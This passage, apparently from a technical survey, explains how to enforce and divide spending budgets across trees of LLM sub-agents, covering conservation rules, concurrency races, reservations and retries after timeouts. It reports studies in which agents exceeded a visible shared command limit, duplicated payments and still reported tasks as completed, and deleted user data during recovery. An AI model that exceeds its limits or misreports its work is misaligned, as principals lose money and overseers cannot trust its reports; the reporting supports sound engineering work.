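| Levels of delegation | Take the longest path | The child has at least one level fewer than its parent |
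| Sensitivity of data | Take the highest | The child's limit is no higher than its parent's |
| Different records seen | Count each record once | A shared list still has room |

The designer can't always consider limits on money and time separately. *On Time, Within Budget* (2026) deals with workflows in which several subtasks become ready at once, and the software has to choose which models to use and how many parallel attempts to run for them. Three attempts in parallel may produce a good answer sooner than three in sequence, but the planner pays for all three even if the first succeeds, so it has to check both its money and its remaining time before launching them.

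### Checking the plan before it runs

If the planner writes out its whole plan first, the software can check every parent's shares before any agent starts. Talluri and colleagues do this in one pass through the task graph, in time proportional to the number of tasks and links. Nobody knows yet how much the planner will spend, so the check has to use a limit on that amount.

Checking the whole plan can find faults that a particular run might miss. *Agentproof* (2026), which presents a tool for checking workflow graphs, describes an email workflow in which messages of normal priority reach a step with no exit. Software that monitors the running system would detect this only when such a message arrived. Budgets can have the same kind of fault. If a workflow launches an expensive specialist only when two tests disagree, the sub-agents' shares might add up to more than the parent's budget on that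 path alone. The workflow could run for months before the tests disagreed and there was no money left for the specialist.

The check is fast enough to be practical. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Agentproof can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Talluri and colleagues report that their software takes 0.65 microseconds to compare an agent's running counts with its limits.

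Talluri and colleagues' other results are weaker evidence about budgets because they come from a proxy harness, a test program that stands in for a real coding environment. The system completed all five multi-agent pipelines in the harness, including two with deliberate faults. But the pipelines averaged only about 6,000 tokens each, less than the smallest preset allows a single agent, so the token limits probably never constrained them. The conservation proof doesn't depend on these measurements, but they can't show that agents doing real work would stay within their shares.

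The bigger limitation is that many planners don't have a complete plan when they start. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that checking a plan in advance requires a fixed, finite graph. None of the systems in the survey could both check complete plans and handle open-ended ones that a model makes up as it goes.

### Checking each launch

The conservation rule doesn't need a complete plan. At each launch, the software can compare the new share with

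B − what the parent has spent − the shares its other children hold

If the new share is no larger than the parent's remaining balance, the software subtracts it from that balance in the same step as the check and starts the sub-agent. The proof that the parts never exceed the whole covers any tree of agents the planner builds, because it doesn't depend on the tree's shape. Detecting dangerous sequences of actions is harder for a monitor, because the agents' next actions aren't known in advance.

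Khan's software library uses its programming language to enforce the subtraction. Each budget is either live or moved, and once a planner has moved a budget to a sub-agent, code that uses it again won't compile. This protects only budgets inside one program.

If software checks the budget only as each sub-agent launches, it may detect a shortage late. In Talluri and colleagues' example, suppose the planner uses one of its 30 iterations to split the task and then launches the sub-agents with 15 and 5 iterations. It has 9 left, so the software refuses to launch the last sub-agent, which needs 10. By then, the first two may have used 110,000 tokens on work that is useless without the third. If the software had checked the whole plan first and counted the planner's iteration, it would have detected the shortage before either of them started.

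Talluri and colleagues criticise systems that check budgets only during a run. In their example, a root agent spends its entire budget and then allocates more to a child. They argue that such a system detects the problem only after the child's first model call. This is true if the software only tracks spending. If it also checks launches, it rejects the child at once because the parent has no budget left to give.

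Using both checks makes sense when the planner knows part of its plan. The advance check finds plans that can't finish, and the launch check keeps the total within the budget even when the planner departs from the plan.

### When the planner changes its plan

A new plan has to fit within what is left of the budget. The software should test whether

what all agents have spent + what running sub-agents still hold + the new shares ≤ B

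Suppose the planner has kept 3 of its 30 iterations and given its sub-agents 13, 9 and 5. The first sub-agent finishes after 8 iterations and returns the other 5. The planner, which has used 2 of its own, is about to launch a reviewer. The planner and the first sub-agent have used 10 iterations, and the two running sub-agents hold 14, which leaves 6. If the planner keeps one for merging the results, the reviewer can have up to 5.

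It is a mistake to check the new plan against the original budget. A plan with 27 new iterations would pass because 27 is less than 30, but with the 10 already used and the 14 still allocated, the total could reach 51. A planner that kept revising its plan could use any number of iterations without ever failing the check.

If the planner replaces a running sub-agent, the software has to stop the sub-agent and settle its unfinished calls before reusing the rest of its share. Zhu and Wang point out that a comparison of shares describes only a single moment, so it doesn't show whether a sub-agent can still spend money its parent has already taken back, which may happen when a reply arrives late.

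Retries can also push a group over its budget. Talluri and colleagues write that retries and new plans draw on the parent's pool. But in their pseudocode, each run of a sub-agent starts a new counter with its full share, and the software checks the group's total only between tasks. If the group has used 29 of its 30 iterations, a sub-agent with a share of 15 could start again and bring the total to 44. Limiting each retry to what remains of the sub-agent's original share would prevent this.

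Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by preventing the planner from changing the task graph during a run. Their software builds the graph from predefined task types and gives each task its tokens once, after the tasks it depends on are complete. An agent can change how it does a task, but it can't add a task with its own budget. Restarting or renaming a task brings no new tokens, and interrupted tasks share a separate recovery pool that never refills. They designed this for managed services such as customer support, where the operator knows the steps in advance. This design would rule out the reviewer in the example, even though the budget has room for one.

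*FactGate* allows new sub-agents but requires a person to approve each one's authorisation, including its budget. A planner that launches dozens of sub-agents needs software that can approve each one's share if it fits within the parent's remaining budget.

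## Sizing each share and handling one that runs out

The conservation rule limits the total of the shares but doesn't determine the size of each one. In the market study, any division of $90 into four shares is safe for the principal, but most divisions would give the fourth sub-agent less than the $45 it needs for data.

### Equal, proportional and negotiated shares

Ye and Tan give three methods. Each begins by holding back a reserve R from the parent's budget B.

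- *Equal* shares give each of n sub-agents (B − R) / n. This suits a planner that knows nothing about how the jobs differ.
- *Proportional* shares give sub-agent j the fraction wⱼ / (w₁ + … + wₙ) of B − R, where wⱼ is the planner's estimate of how hard its job is.
- *Negotiated* shares start from requests. Each sub-agent asks for an amount, and a coordinator decides what to grant, with a cap so that none can claim too much.

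Suppose the planner in the market study keeps $9 of its $90 as the reserve, leaving $81 to share out. It rates the difficulty of the four jobs 1, 1, 2 and 4. In a negotiation, the sub-agents would ask for $10, $12, $15 and $60, and the cap would be half the $81. The jobs actually cost $10, $10, $15 and $45.

| Method | Shares | The fourth sub-agent is short by | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
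| Equal | $20.25 each | $24.75 | The reserve and the money left from both $10 jobs |
| Proportional | $10.12, $10.12, $20.25, $40.50 | $4.50 | The reserve |
| Negotiated | $10, $12, $15, $40.50 | $4.50 | The reserve |

With proportional shares, the fourth sub-agent spends its $40.50, and the planner gives it another $4.50 from the reserve. The others finish and return 12 cents, 12 cents and $5.25. The planner ends with $10, including a cent it never handed out. Equal shares also leave $10, but the fourth sub-agent can't buy all its data until both $10 jobs finish, so a good estimate saves time in this case but doesn't save money.

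The software has to subtract every top-up from the reserve. Ye and Tan calculate the available money as the reserve plus any money that finished agents didn't spend. If the reserve stayed at $9 after a top-up, the planner could hand out the same money twice.

Ye and Tan never vary the size of the reserve in their experiments, and their usual 10–15% looks low for a small group. If n sub-agents get equal shares, the reserve must be 1/(n + 1) of the budget to match one share, which is 10% for nine sub-agents but 20% for four. A planner with four sub-agents and a 10% reserve therefore can't cover one that needs twice its share until others return unspent budget. Such overruns are common; in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents four times on each problem, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

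### Estimating what a job will cost

Experts' estimates of a task's difficulty are a poor guide to how many tokens it will take. Bai and colleagues compared the token use of eight models on 500 coding problems with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need. The rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

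The models' own forecasts were not much better. Their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Forecasting cost less than 6% as much as the task itself for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much as the task for two older Claude models.

This is a problem for negotiated shares, because the cap protects the planner from sub-agents that request too much, but they are more likely to request too little. A planner could correct for this by comparing past requests with actual use. If past jobs used 1.5 times what the sub-agents requested, it could multiply new requests by 1.5.

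For recurring work, measured costs are a better starting point than any forecast. Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends running a representative set of tasks without a budget, then starting near the 99th percentile, an amount that covers 99 runs in 100. That is sensible for one agent but wasteful for a planner dividing a fixed sum. Suppose a job usually costs $10, but one in a hundred costs $40. Giving each of ten jobs $40 would tie up $400. Giving each job $12 and keeping a $30 reserve would take only $150, and the money would run out only if two or more of the jobs were expensive. If the jobs are independent, that happens in fewer than one in 200 sets of ten.

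### Dividing the budget by what each phase would gain

A step's contribution to the result matters as well as its cost, because an expensive step may add little. In *ZEBRA*, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) ask a model to estimate how much each phase of a task would gain from more money, then use an algorithm to divide the budget. They treat the division as a continuous knapsack problem, which means filling a limited space with the most valuable contents when any quantity of each is allowed.

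For each phase, the model estimates how many tokens would bring about half of the possible quality and how many would bring 90%. It also estimates a ceiling, a, on what the phase can contribute. The software then fits a curve:

quality from x dollars = a × (1 − e^(−bx))

A larger b means that the phase approaches its ceiling sooner. Each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and after x dollars the gain per dollar is a × b × e^(−bx). In the best split, this rate is the same for every phase that gets money. Otherwise, moving a dollar from a phase with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the total. If the common rate is λ, each phase gets

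x = (1/b) × ln(ab/λ)

or nothing, if ab is less than λ. The software tries values of λ until the amounts add up to the budget.

For example, a report with a $6 budget might have three phases. Drafting has a = 0.5 and b = 1, revision has a = 0.9 and b = 0.25, and formatting has a = 0.1 and b = 0.5.

| λ tried | Drafting | Revision | Formatting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $1.61 | $3.24 | $0 | $4.85, too little |
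| 0.05 | $2.30 | $6.02 | $0 | $8.32, too much |
| 0.0795 | $1.84 | $4.16 | $0 | $6.00 |

The total quality is about 1.00, compared with 0.85 for three equal shares of $2. Formatting gets nothing because its first dollar would add at most 0.05, less than the last dollar given to each of the other phases adds. If the report must be formatted, the designer has to set a minimum for that phase before the software divides the rest.

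Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested two versions on 150 programming problems. One adds the phases' qualities, as in the example, and the other multiplies them, since one weak phase can ruin the result. With half the usual budget, the multiplying version kept 94.4% of the score the system reached without a limit, the adding version kept 92.0%, and having a model divide the money directly kept 88.1%. With 80% of the usual budget, the figures were 97.5%, 98.1% and 94.3%, respectively. The advantage came from the medium and hard problems.

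A much simpler method, dividing the half-sized budget in proportion to what each phase used in earlier runs, matched the adding version and scored about one point below the multiplying one. On a question-answering task with three phases, equal shares did as well as ZEBRA's. The algorithm is therefore most useful for a new kind of task with no earlier runs to go by.

ZEBRA's benefit also has to justify the cost of estimating the curves, which the main comparison left out. That extra cost was about a third of the half-sized budget, but the budgets were only about a cent per problem, and the estimate would be a much smaller part of a $90 study. ZEBRA also needs a fixed list of phases, so it doesn't suit a planner that decides what to launch as it goes.

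### Whether agents use their budgets well

An agent given a bigger share doesn't necessarily do more work. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web research agents separate limits on searches and page visits. When they raised both limits from 10 to 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one set of hard questions rose only from 10.3% to 12.6%. The model made about 14 searches per question on average and left the rest unused, often because it assessed the task as complete.

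The researchers then displayed the remaining calls after every step. Accuracy reached 12.8% with limits of 10 and 14.6% with limits of 100. With limits of 100, the display raised accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. It is also easy to add, so a planner that enlarges a share should show the sub-agent its new balance.

Anthropic offers a similar countdown for some Claude models but warns against setting it too low. A model told it has 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early. A planner that divides its budget into many small shares may therefore pay for sub-agents that barely start. The countdown can help an agent pace itself, but it is advisory and counts each piece of text only once, while the provider charges for text every time the model re-reads it. The software therefore still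 has to enforce the spending limit.

Ye and Tan's code-review test shows that limits can greatly reduce token use, but it is hard to tell how much they reduce success. One agent wrote a program, and another tested it and asked for changes. The pair worked on each of 70 problems twice, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The pair saw its budget only in the limited runs. With the limits, average use was 90% lower, falling from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%.

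That is 37 problems solved instead of 42. With a p-value of 0.13, the test neither establishes that the limits reduced success nor rules it out. It also doesn't show which limit was responsible. The limited pair used on average only 7% of its 50,000 tokens, so the token limit probably mattered little. The lower cap on rounds and the visible budget are likelier causes. A few runaway runs also raised the average for the unlimited pair, whose standard deviation was about twice the mean.

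In another of Ye and Tan's tests, tighter limits came with a clearer drop in accuracy. A model solved 86% of 50 logic puzzles when it had 90 seconds and a medium level of reasoning, but 70% when it had 30 seconds and no extended reasoning. If every timeout counted as a failure, timeouts accounted for 13 of the 15 failures under the tighter limits.

### Recognising that a share won't be enough

A sub-agent that knows it will run out of budget can ask for help while it still has enough left to explain the problem. Current models aren't good at predicting this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed them and asked the same model at each step how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Even in the best pairing of model and task, the range contained the true figure only about half the time,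 and the ranges that missed were mostly too low. In runs that eventually failed, the models still usually predicted success after using 60% of the budget.

The warnings were useful when they came. Stopping a run at the first answer of "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used by failed runs, but would also have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures leave out the tokens used to ask the question at every step.

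Software can give a cruder warning without relying on the model's judgement. Ye and Tan suggest tracking whichever limit is closest to running out and warning the agent when it has used 80% of it. The agent can use the remaining 20% to summarise its unfinished work. Without this margin, a sub-agent may reach its limit mid-step and return nothing usable.

### Four responses to an exhausted share

A sub-agent that runs out of budget can return a partial result, ask its parent for more, have the request passed up to the principal, or stop. A partial result is often useful in research, where covering eight of ten competitors may be enough, but it is of little use when the job is a single purchase, since $40.50 doesn't buy a $45 dataset. The planner also has to know that the result is incomplete. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, a field in the final message of a run shows whether the task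 succeeded or hit a limit.

Asking the parent preserves the work already done. In the market study, a $4.50 top-up finishes the data purchase, whereas a replacement might need the full $45 to start again. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle. The planner sets each sub-agent's goal, context, tools and step budget, and a sub-agent that gets stuck can pause and request a change to any of them. It must report its progress and attach evidence, and the planner then revises or ends the assignment.

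With one model, the system succeeded on 55.5% of a set of changing, interactive tasks, compared with 44.5% for a single agent, and cost 36% less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing budgets, because sub-agents could also request new goals and tools. The design limits the planner's rounds but not the sum of the budgets it hands out, so a principal who wanted a firm total would have to add the conservation rule. *AOrchestra* instead subtracts a weighted cost from the score its planner tries to maximise, which encourages lower spending but doesn't cap the cost of any run.

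A planner shouldn't grant every request for more budget. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on a problem stopped improving in the more expensive runs, which often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. A sub-agent that has used up its share may be close to finishing or going in circles, and its estimate of what it still needs is probably too low. A reasonable default is to grant one limited top-up if the sub-agent shows evidence of progress.

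Stopping makes sense when the limit was meant to be final. When a run reaches its budget in Docker's agent program, it ends without offering to continue, and the user has to edit the settings file to raise the limit. When a run reaches its iteration limit, however, the program asks the user whether to continue.

### Who can approve more

A parent can approve a top-up from money it already holds, because the total for the tree stays the same. If it has too little, it can request more from its own parent, and so on up to the root. If the root budget can't cover the request, only the principal can approve more.

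| Where the extra money comes from | Who can approve it | Effect on the tree's limit |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's reserve, or money that finished sub-agents returned | The parent | None |
| Money that a running sub-agent still holds | The parent, after the software has taken it back | None |
| Outside the root budget | The principal | Rises by the amount approved |

When a planner replaces a sub-agent that has run out of money, the principal still has to approve any increase in the total budget. Suppose the fourth sub-agent has spent its $40.50 and the planner replaces it with another that gets a new $40.50 grant. The study can now cost $140.50, though the principal approved $100. No sub-agent has exceeded its own limit, and the replacement may have the same name and instructions as the original, so the increase is easy to miss. If the replacement has to draw on the parent's pool, as in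 Talluri and colleagues' design, the planner can give it no more than the reserve and whatever the other sub-agents have returned, which is at most $14.50.

### How often to ask the principal

Interruptions take up time on both sides. The nearest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who tried consulting the planner every 5, 10 or 20 steps instead of waiting for a sub-agent to ask. Frequent checks helped sub-agents recover when the researchers took away a tool, but they cost more and could disrupt the work enough to lower overall success. A human principal is slower to answer than a planner, so the delays would probably be longer.

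A rough calculation shows when it is worth asking a person to approve a top-up. If answering takes five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, each question costs $5. If that person would refuse one request in five, asking saves an average of $2 on a $10 top-up and $10 on a $50 one, so the break-even point is a $25 top-up. For irreversible actions, the possible harm matters more than the price, and a much smaller request may be worth asking about.

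This doesn't entitle the planner to approve anything under $25 itself. The principal can instead approve a contingency at the start, such as $100 for the study and up to $25 more if the planner needs it. The tree can then spend up to $125, all of it approved, and in most runs the planner won't need to ask again. Bai and colleagues suggest asking before an expensive run begins, since models' cost forecasts are too rough for quoting a price but may be good enough to flag an expensive task.

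When the planner has to ask the principal, it can combine requests from several sub-agents and send them while there is still budget for other work. If nobody answers, the sub-agents should save their progress and wait, because the principal may be asleep and hasn't approved the requests.

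## Stopping concurrent sub-agents from overspending together

A planner can give each sub-agent a sensible share and still go over budget if the sub-agents draw on one balance at the same time. This race condition underlies the delegation entries in Khan's catalogue. Khan reproduced it with three sub-agents that each make one model call. They share a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. The software estimates that a call will cost 31 units, but each call actually costs 23.

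| Step | What happens | Balance on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first sub-agent checks that 60 covers 31 and sends its call | 60 |
| 2 | The second does the same | 60 |
| 3 | The third does the same | 60 |
| 4 | The first call finishes and the software subtracts 23 | 37 |
| 5 | The second call finishes | 14 |
| 6 | The third call finishes | −9 |

The three calls cost 69 units, 9 more than the budget.

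The same code is safe when the sub-agents run one after another. The second would find 37 units left and go ahead, and the third would find 14 and stop. A developer who tests with one sub-agent at a time will therefore never see the fault. It also doesn't appear when the budget is large enough. Khan tried budgets of 50, 60, 69 and 100 units, and the program overspent only with 50 and 60.

The race can also happen on a single processor. Khan's Python program runs one piece of code at a time, but while one sub-agent waits for the model's reply, the program moves on to the next, which checks the balance before the first one's spending has been deducted.

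The size of the overspend depends on how large each charge is. Suppose n sub-agents can each have one charge outstanding, no charge exceeds c, and the software always checks that the balance covers at least c. Then the most they can overspend is

(n − 1) × c

Twenty sub-agents making eight-cent model calls could overspend a $500 budget by at most $1.52, which hardly matters. If $400 is left and four sub-agents each place a $400 order, they overspend by $1,200. Preventing the race is therefore more urgent for purchases and irreversible actions than for model calls.

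### Showing agents the balance

Showing every agent the current balance reduced overspending in one test but didn't reliably prevent it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier with a shared limit of 20 commands. With no enforcement, all five runs went over the limit, using 57 to 72 commands. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. When the software refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20, and average progress on the task didn't fall.

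These overruns could have happened without a race, since an agent can see a count of 25, ignore the limit and run another command. A race would make the display even less useful, because the count can't include commands that other agents are about to run.

Fixed quotas prevented overspending as well as refusal did. When the executor had 14 commands and the verifier had 6, no run exceeded its limit. Four of the five runs completed the task, compared with two of five under the shared limit, but the shared-limit runs also had to pass an extra sign-off check, so the difference doesn't show that quotas are better.

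An earlier guard that Heng tried made no difference in 27 runs because it monitored a ledger inside the task, while the teams ran 22 to 67 shell commands that the ledger didn't record. A designer should check that the software counts usage in the same unit as the limit.

### What the safe versions gave up

Khan compared the racing program with four others. Two used a lock on the shared balance, the fix that maintainers usually recommend, and two split the budget into three equal shares before launching any sub-agents. Each version ran 30 times.

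| Version | Budget | Runs over budget | Sub-agents that ran | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Python | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Shared balance with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Split in advance, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Split in advance, in Rust | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

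The average of 1 in the third row comes from a much shorter prompt, so the spending in that row isn't comparable with the others. Because Khan kept the reservation at 31 units, the row still shows which sub-agents the lock lets through.

A sub-agent takes the lock, reserves 31 units, releases the lock, makes its call and then returns the 8 units it didn't use. No sub-agent holds the lock while waiting for the model, so calls can overlap if the balance covers all their reservations. Here the first reservation left 29 of the 60 units, two too few for the second, although two calls would have used only 46. If a refused sub-agent had waited for the first call to finish, it would have found 37 units and could have run, leaving 14, too few for the third. A queue would have raised the number of completed calls from one to two, but they would have run in sequence.

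Splitting 60 units three ways gave each sub-agent 20, and the software refused all three. A better estimate wouldn't have helped, because a call actually uses 23 units. With 100 units, each sub-agent got 33, so all three ran, leaving 31 units. A locked balance would have needed 93 units to let all three run at once. In general, the number of calls that can overlap is the balance divided by the reservation, rounded down.

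The 30 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Khan set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their word choice, to zero, so the runs of each version nearly repeat one another. Khan also deliberately wrote the fault into the code and used only one set of numbers, so the runs demonstrate how the fault works but not how often real systems overspend this way.

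### Budgets that a program can't copy

A lock protects the balance only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan's library prevents one such mistake by using Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. If a budget of 60 is stored as an ordinary number, a program can copy it to several sub-agents, and each will then hold 60. Khan's budgets have no copy operation, and spending from a budget or splitting it uses up the original and produces new ones.

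To test this, Khan wrote three versions of the racing program in Rust. One gave the same budget to two sub-agents, another tried to copy the budget, and the third kept using the parent's budget after splitting it. The compiler rejected all three, so none of them could run.

This protects against programmer error, but it doesn't make the cap stricter, since the locked versions never overspent either. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as the Rust library when both used the same estimates. Ye and Tan's software, which checks at run time, also did as well in another test with a two-cent budget. In every case the program enforces the cap by subtracting an estimate before a call, so the cap is only as good as that estimate.

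Using Rust doesn't by itself prevent concurrent requests from overspending, either. liter-llm, a Rust library for calling language models, has a "hard" budget mode that rejects requests once spending reaches the limit. The library adds each charge to the total in a single uninterruptible step, so no charge is lost. But it adds the charge only after the response arrives, so several requests can pass the budget check before any of them is counted, and the documentation warns that concurrent requests may together overshoot the limit.

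Most of the incidents in Khan's catalogue come from Python frameworks, where the compiler can't catch a budget being used twice. Khan's Python version marks a budget as used and raises an error if the program uses it again, so the mistake shows up only when that code runs. A Python developer can still get much of the benefit by making one function the only way to call the model and putting the reservation inside it, so that other code doesn't need a separate check.

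### Checking before a call or after it

Many frameworks check spending after a call or don't check it at all. Khan compared his library with five common setups on a task in which a single agent keeps retrying. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen limit the number of steps. The other two setups add up costs after each call. One is a callback (code attached to LangGraph), and the other is LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to model providers. With a budget of two cents, all five overspent in all 30 runs, while Khan's library never did. These runs also used a temperature of zero, so they too are nearly repeats of one another.

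A smaller test, with a budget of 0.54 cents and ten runs per setup, shows why the setups fail. The last two columns give average spending as a share of the budget.

| Setup | What it checks | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 | Steps | 118% | 881% |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 | Steps | 80% | 1,395% |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 | Steps | 32% | 908% |
| LangGraph with a callback | Cost, after each call | 116% | 168% |
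| LiteLLM | Cost, after each call | 105% | 168% |
| Khan's library | Highest possible cost, before each call | 12% | 0% |

A step limit takes no account of what each step costs, so it can keep one model within budget and let another spend many times as much. Setups that check spending after each call stay much closer to the budget, because they overspend only on the call that crosses it. Khan's library went over 0% of the time, but only because it refused the first call to Claude, which could have cost more than the whole budget, so the agent did no work.

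Several sub-agents may each have such a call in progress, so the overspend can reach n × c. This is tolerable when calls are cheap, provided the designer leaves room for it. For example, if 20 sub-agents share a $5 budget and no call costs more than eight cents, setting the software's limit to $3.40 leaves $1.60, enough for one last call by each. No sensible margin would cover $400 purchases, so the software has to check the budget before each one.

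In an example OpenAI gives developers, an application checks its budget before making a call. It has two cents to answer a customer's question. The first reply costs one cent and another could cost up to 1.46 cents, so the application stops. For sub-agents working in parallel, it would also have to subtract the 1.46 cents from the budget in the same step as the check, before sending the request. Otherwise two sub-agents could each find two cents available and both go ahead.

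### How much to reserve

The software has to reserve the most a call could cost, which is usually well above its actual cost. By default, Khan's library estimates the number of tokens in the prompt from its length in bytes, though a token usually covers several bytes, and assumes the reply will be as long as the settings allow. Over 5,190 calls, the library reserved 2.5 times the actual cost at the median and 6.2 times on average. An adaptive estimate lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly lowered the median to close to 1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

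Over-reserving doesn't raise the bill, because the software returns the excess after each call, but it reduces how many sub-agents can work at once. If each call costs eight cents, a $5 balance can hold about 25 reservations at 2.5 times the cost but only ten at 6.2 times. If a planner launched 20 sub-agents at the higher ratio, half would be waiting or refused, with nearly all the money unspent.

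Over-reserving also leaves money unused at the end. Khan connected his library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave one agent 40 small tasks and five cents. The agent completed 22 tasks and spent 4.04 cents before the software refused the other 18. Each call cost about 0.18 cents, but the software reserved 5.64 times as much, or roughly 1.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents was too little for another reservation, though it would have paid for about five more tasks.

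Four sub-agents sharing a five-cent pool in the same framework spent 4.00 cents in total and completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. If their reservations were also about a cent each, the pool could hold four at once only until the sub-agents had together spent a little under a cent. After that, one sub-agent's reservation could block another's. A planner that needs all four results would do better to give each sub-agent a protected share.

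Reserving too little is worse, because the cap then fails. In the 0.54-cent test, Khan also ran a Python version of his method with a cruder estimate. This version checked before every call and still spent 168% of the budget on Claude.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for it even when the user can't see it. Khan puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. The two main providers count it toward the limit on a reply's length. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, `max_tokens` is a hard cap on reasoning and answer together, and the output limit in OpenAI's *Create a model response* also includes reasoning tokens. Khan assumes the opposite, and if he were right, no reservation based on that limit would be safe.

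A safe reservation is therefore possible, but it can be much larger than the actual cost. At $20 per million output tokens, a limit of 16,000 tokens means reserving 32 cents for the output. If the model uses only 1,000 tokens, the output costs 2 cents.

Lowering the limit shrinks the reservation but can waste the call. *Responses API* (2026), a report on OpenAI's developer forum, describes replies in which reasoning used up the whole limit, so the user paid for an empty answer. A sub-agent that receives one may well try again. For routine jobs, it is safer to tell the model to reason less and to leave some room under the limit.

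Khan advises relying mainly on providers' own reasoning controls, such as Anthropic's thinking budget. But Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes that budget as a target that actual use may not match, and `max_tokens` as the ceiling. The software should therefore calculate its reservations from `max_tokens`.

The limit applies to one request, and a sub-agent that uses tools makes a new request after each result. Thirty requests with a 32-cent limit could cost $9.60 in output alone. Reserving that much at launch would tie up money that the sub-agent will almost certainly not need. The planner can instead give the sub-agent a smaller share, such as $2, and have the software reserve money for each request from that share.

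### Charges that arrive after the call

Some costs depend on things that can't be determined in advance. OpenAI's example uses made-up prices for a million input tokens: $2 if the provider already has the text in its cache, $4 normally, and $8 if it has to store the text there. To be safe, a program has to reserve money at the $8 price, which may be four times what the input turns out to cost. The example leaves out charges for tools the provider runs, so a sub-agent that uses them could exceed its budget even if every token estimate were right.

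Returning the unused part of a reservation is also risky because the software depends on the reported usage figure. Khan cites four reports from Pydantic AI users of missing or wrong figures. When a program cancels a reply midway, as a planner might when it stops a sub-agent, the final figure may never arrive.

Khan simulated the effect of underreported usage with costs from 1,000 real calls. When the provider reported usage correctly, none of 1,000 sessions overspent. When it reported half the true amount, 666 sessions overspent, and the average overspend across all 1,000 was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session overspent, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every three calls cut that average to 23%. A designer who can't get billing data that quickly can have the software keep the full reservation whenever a usage figure is missing or looks too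 low.

Purchases are easier to reserve for, because the price of a $400 order is known in advance and the software can reserve that amount plus any fees. The hardest case is an outside service with no stated maximum, such as one that bills by the amount of data it processes, because no reservation is certain to be large enough. The planner can make these calls itself instead of delegating them, or allow one at a time and wait for each charge before permitting the next, so that only one unexpected bill can arrive before the software stops the work.

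## Returning budget after crashes, timeouts and retries

A tree of agents can overspend when a parent takes back a share too soon, even if every parent follows the conservation rule and the software prevents races. In Zhu and Wang's example, the root budget allows two payments, and the planner gives one to worker A and one to worker B.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but no reply arrives.
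3. The planner decides that A has died and takes back A's share.
4. B spends the refunded share on another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through late.

The principal approved two payments and the workers made three, although the recorded shares never totaled more than two. In step 3, the planner wrongly treated a missing reply as proof that A hadn't paid. It can't distinguish a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late. A longer timeout makes this mistake rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

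### How agents react to a missing reply

An agent that gets no clear answer often tries again. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on high-risk actions, such as payments, whose outcome was uncertain. The agent requested the same action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 46% after a timeout.

Good models check whether an action has happened before they retry it, but this works only if the first request has already taken effect. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) told agents to perform each action exactly once and then made some requests fail. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of cases, because the check found nothing and the original request arrived afterwards.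 In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a planner can't rely on a sub-agent's report when deciding how much budget to return.

Both experiments created the failures deliberately. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied failures that arose from agents' own code, in recorded runs on a test environment called AppWorld. They estimate that when a block of code failed after making some of its changes, a harmful recovery followed 24.6% of the time. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the others deleted user data or took a new wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product.

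### Keeping uncertain payments charged

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep a share charged until there is proof of what happened. Every payment goes through a *gateway*, a trusted program between the agents and the outside service, and follows these steps:

1. **Move the share.** The planner's balance falls when the worker's rises, so only one of them can spend the money.
2. **Reserve the maximum.** Before the worker sends anything, the software sets aside the most the payment could cost. It records the recipient, the action and a key that identifies this payment.
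3. **Quarantine the reservation.** The software marks the money as possibly spent and signs a permit for the payment. Only then does the request go to the gateway.
4. **Settle on evidence.** If a signed receipt arrives, the software charges the actual cost and returns the rest. If the gateway certifies that it never accepted the request and never will, the whole amount returns.
5. **Otherwise, keep it charged.** The software can go on asking the gateway, or an administrator can write the money off.

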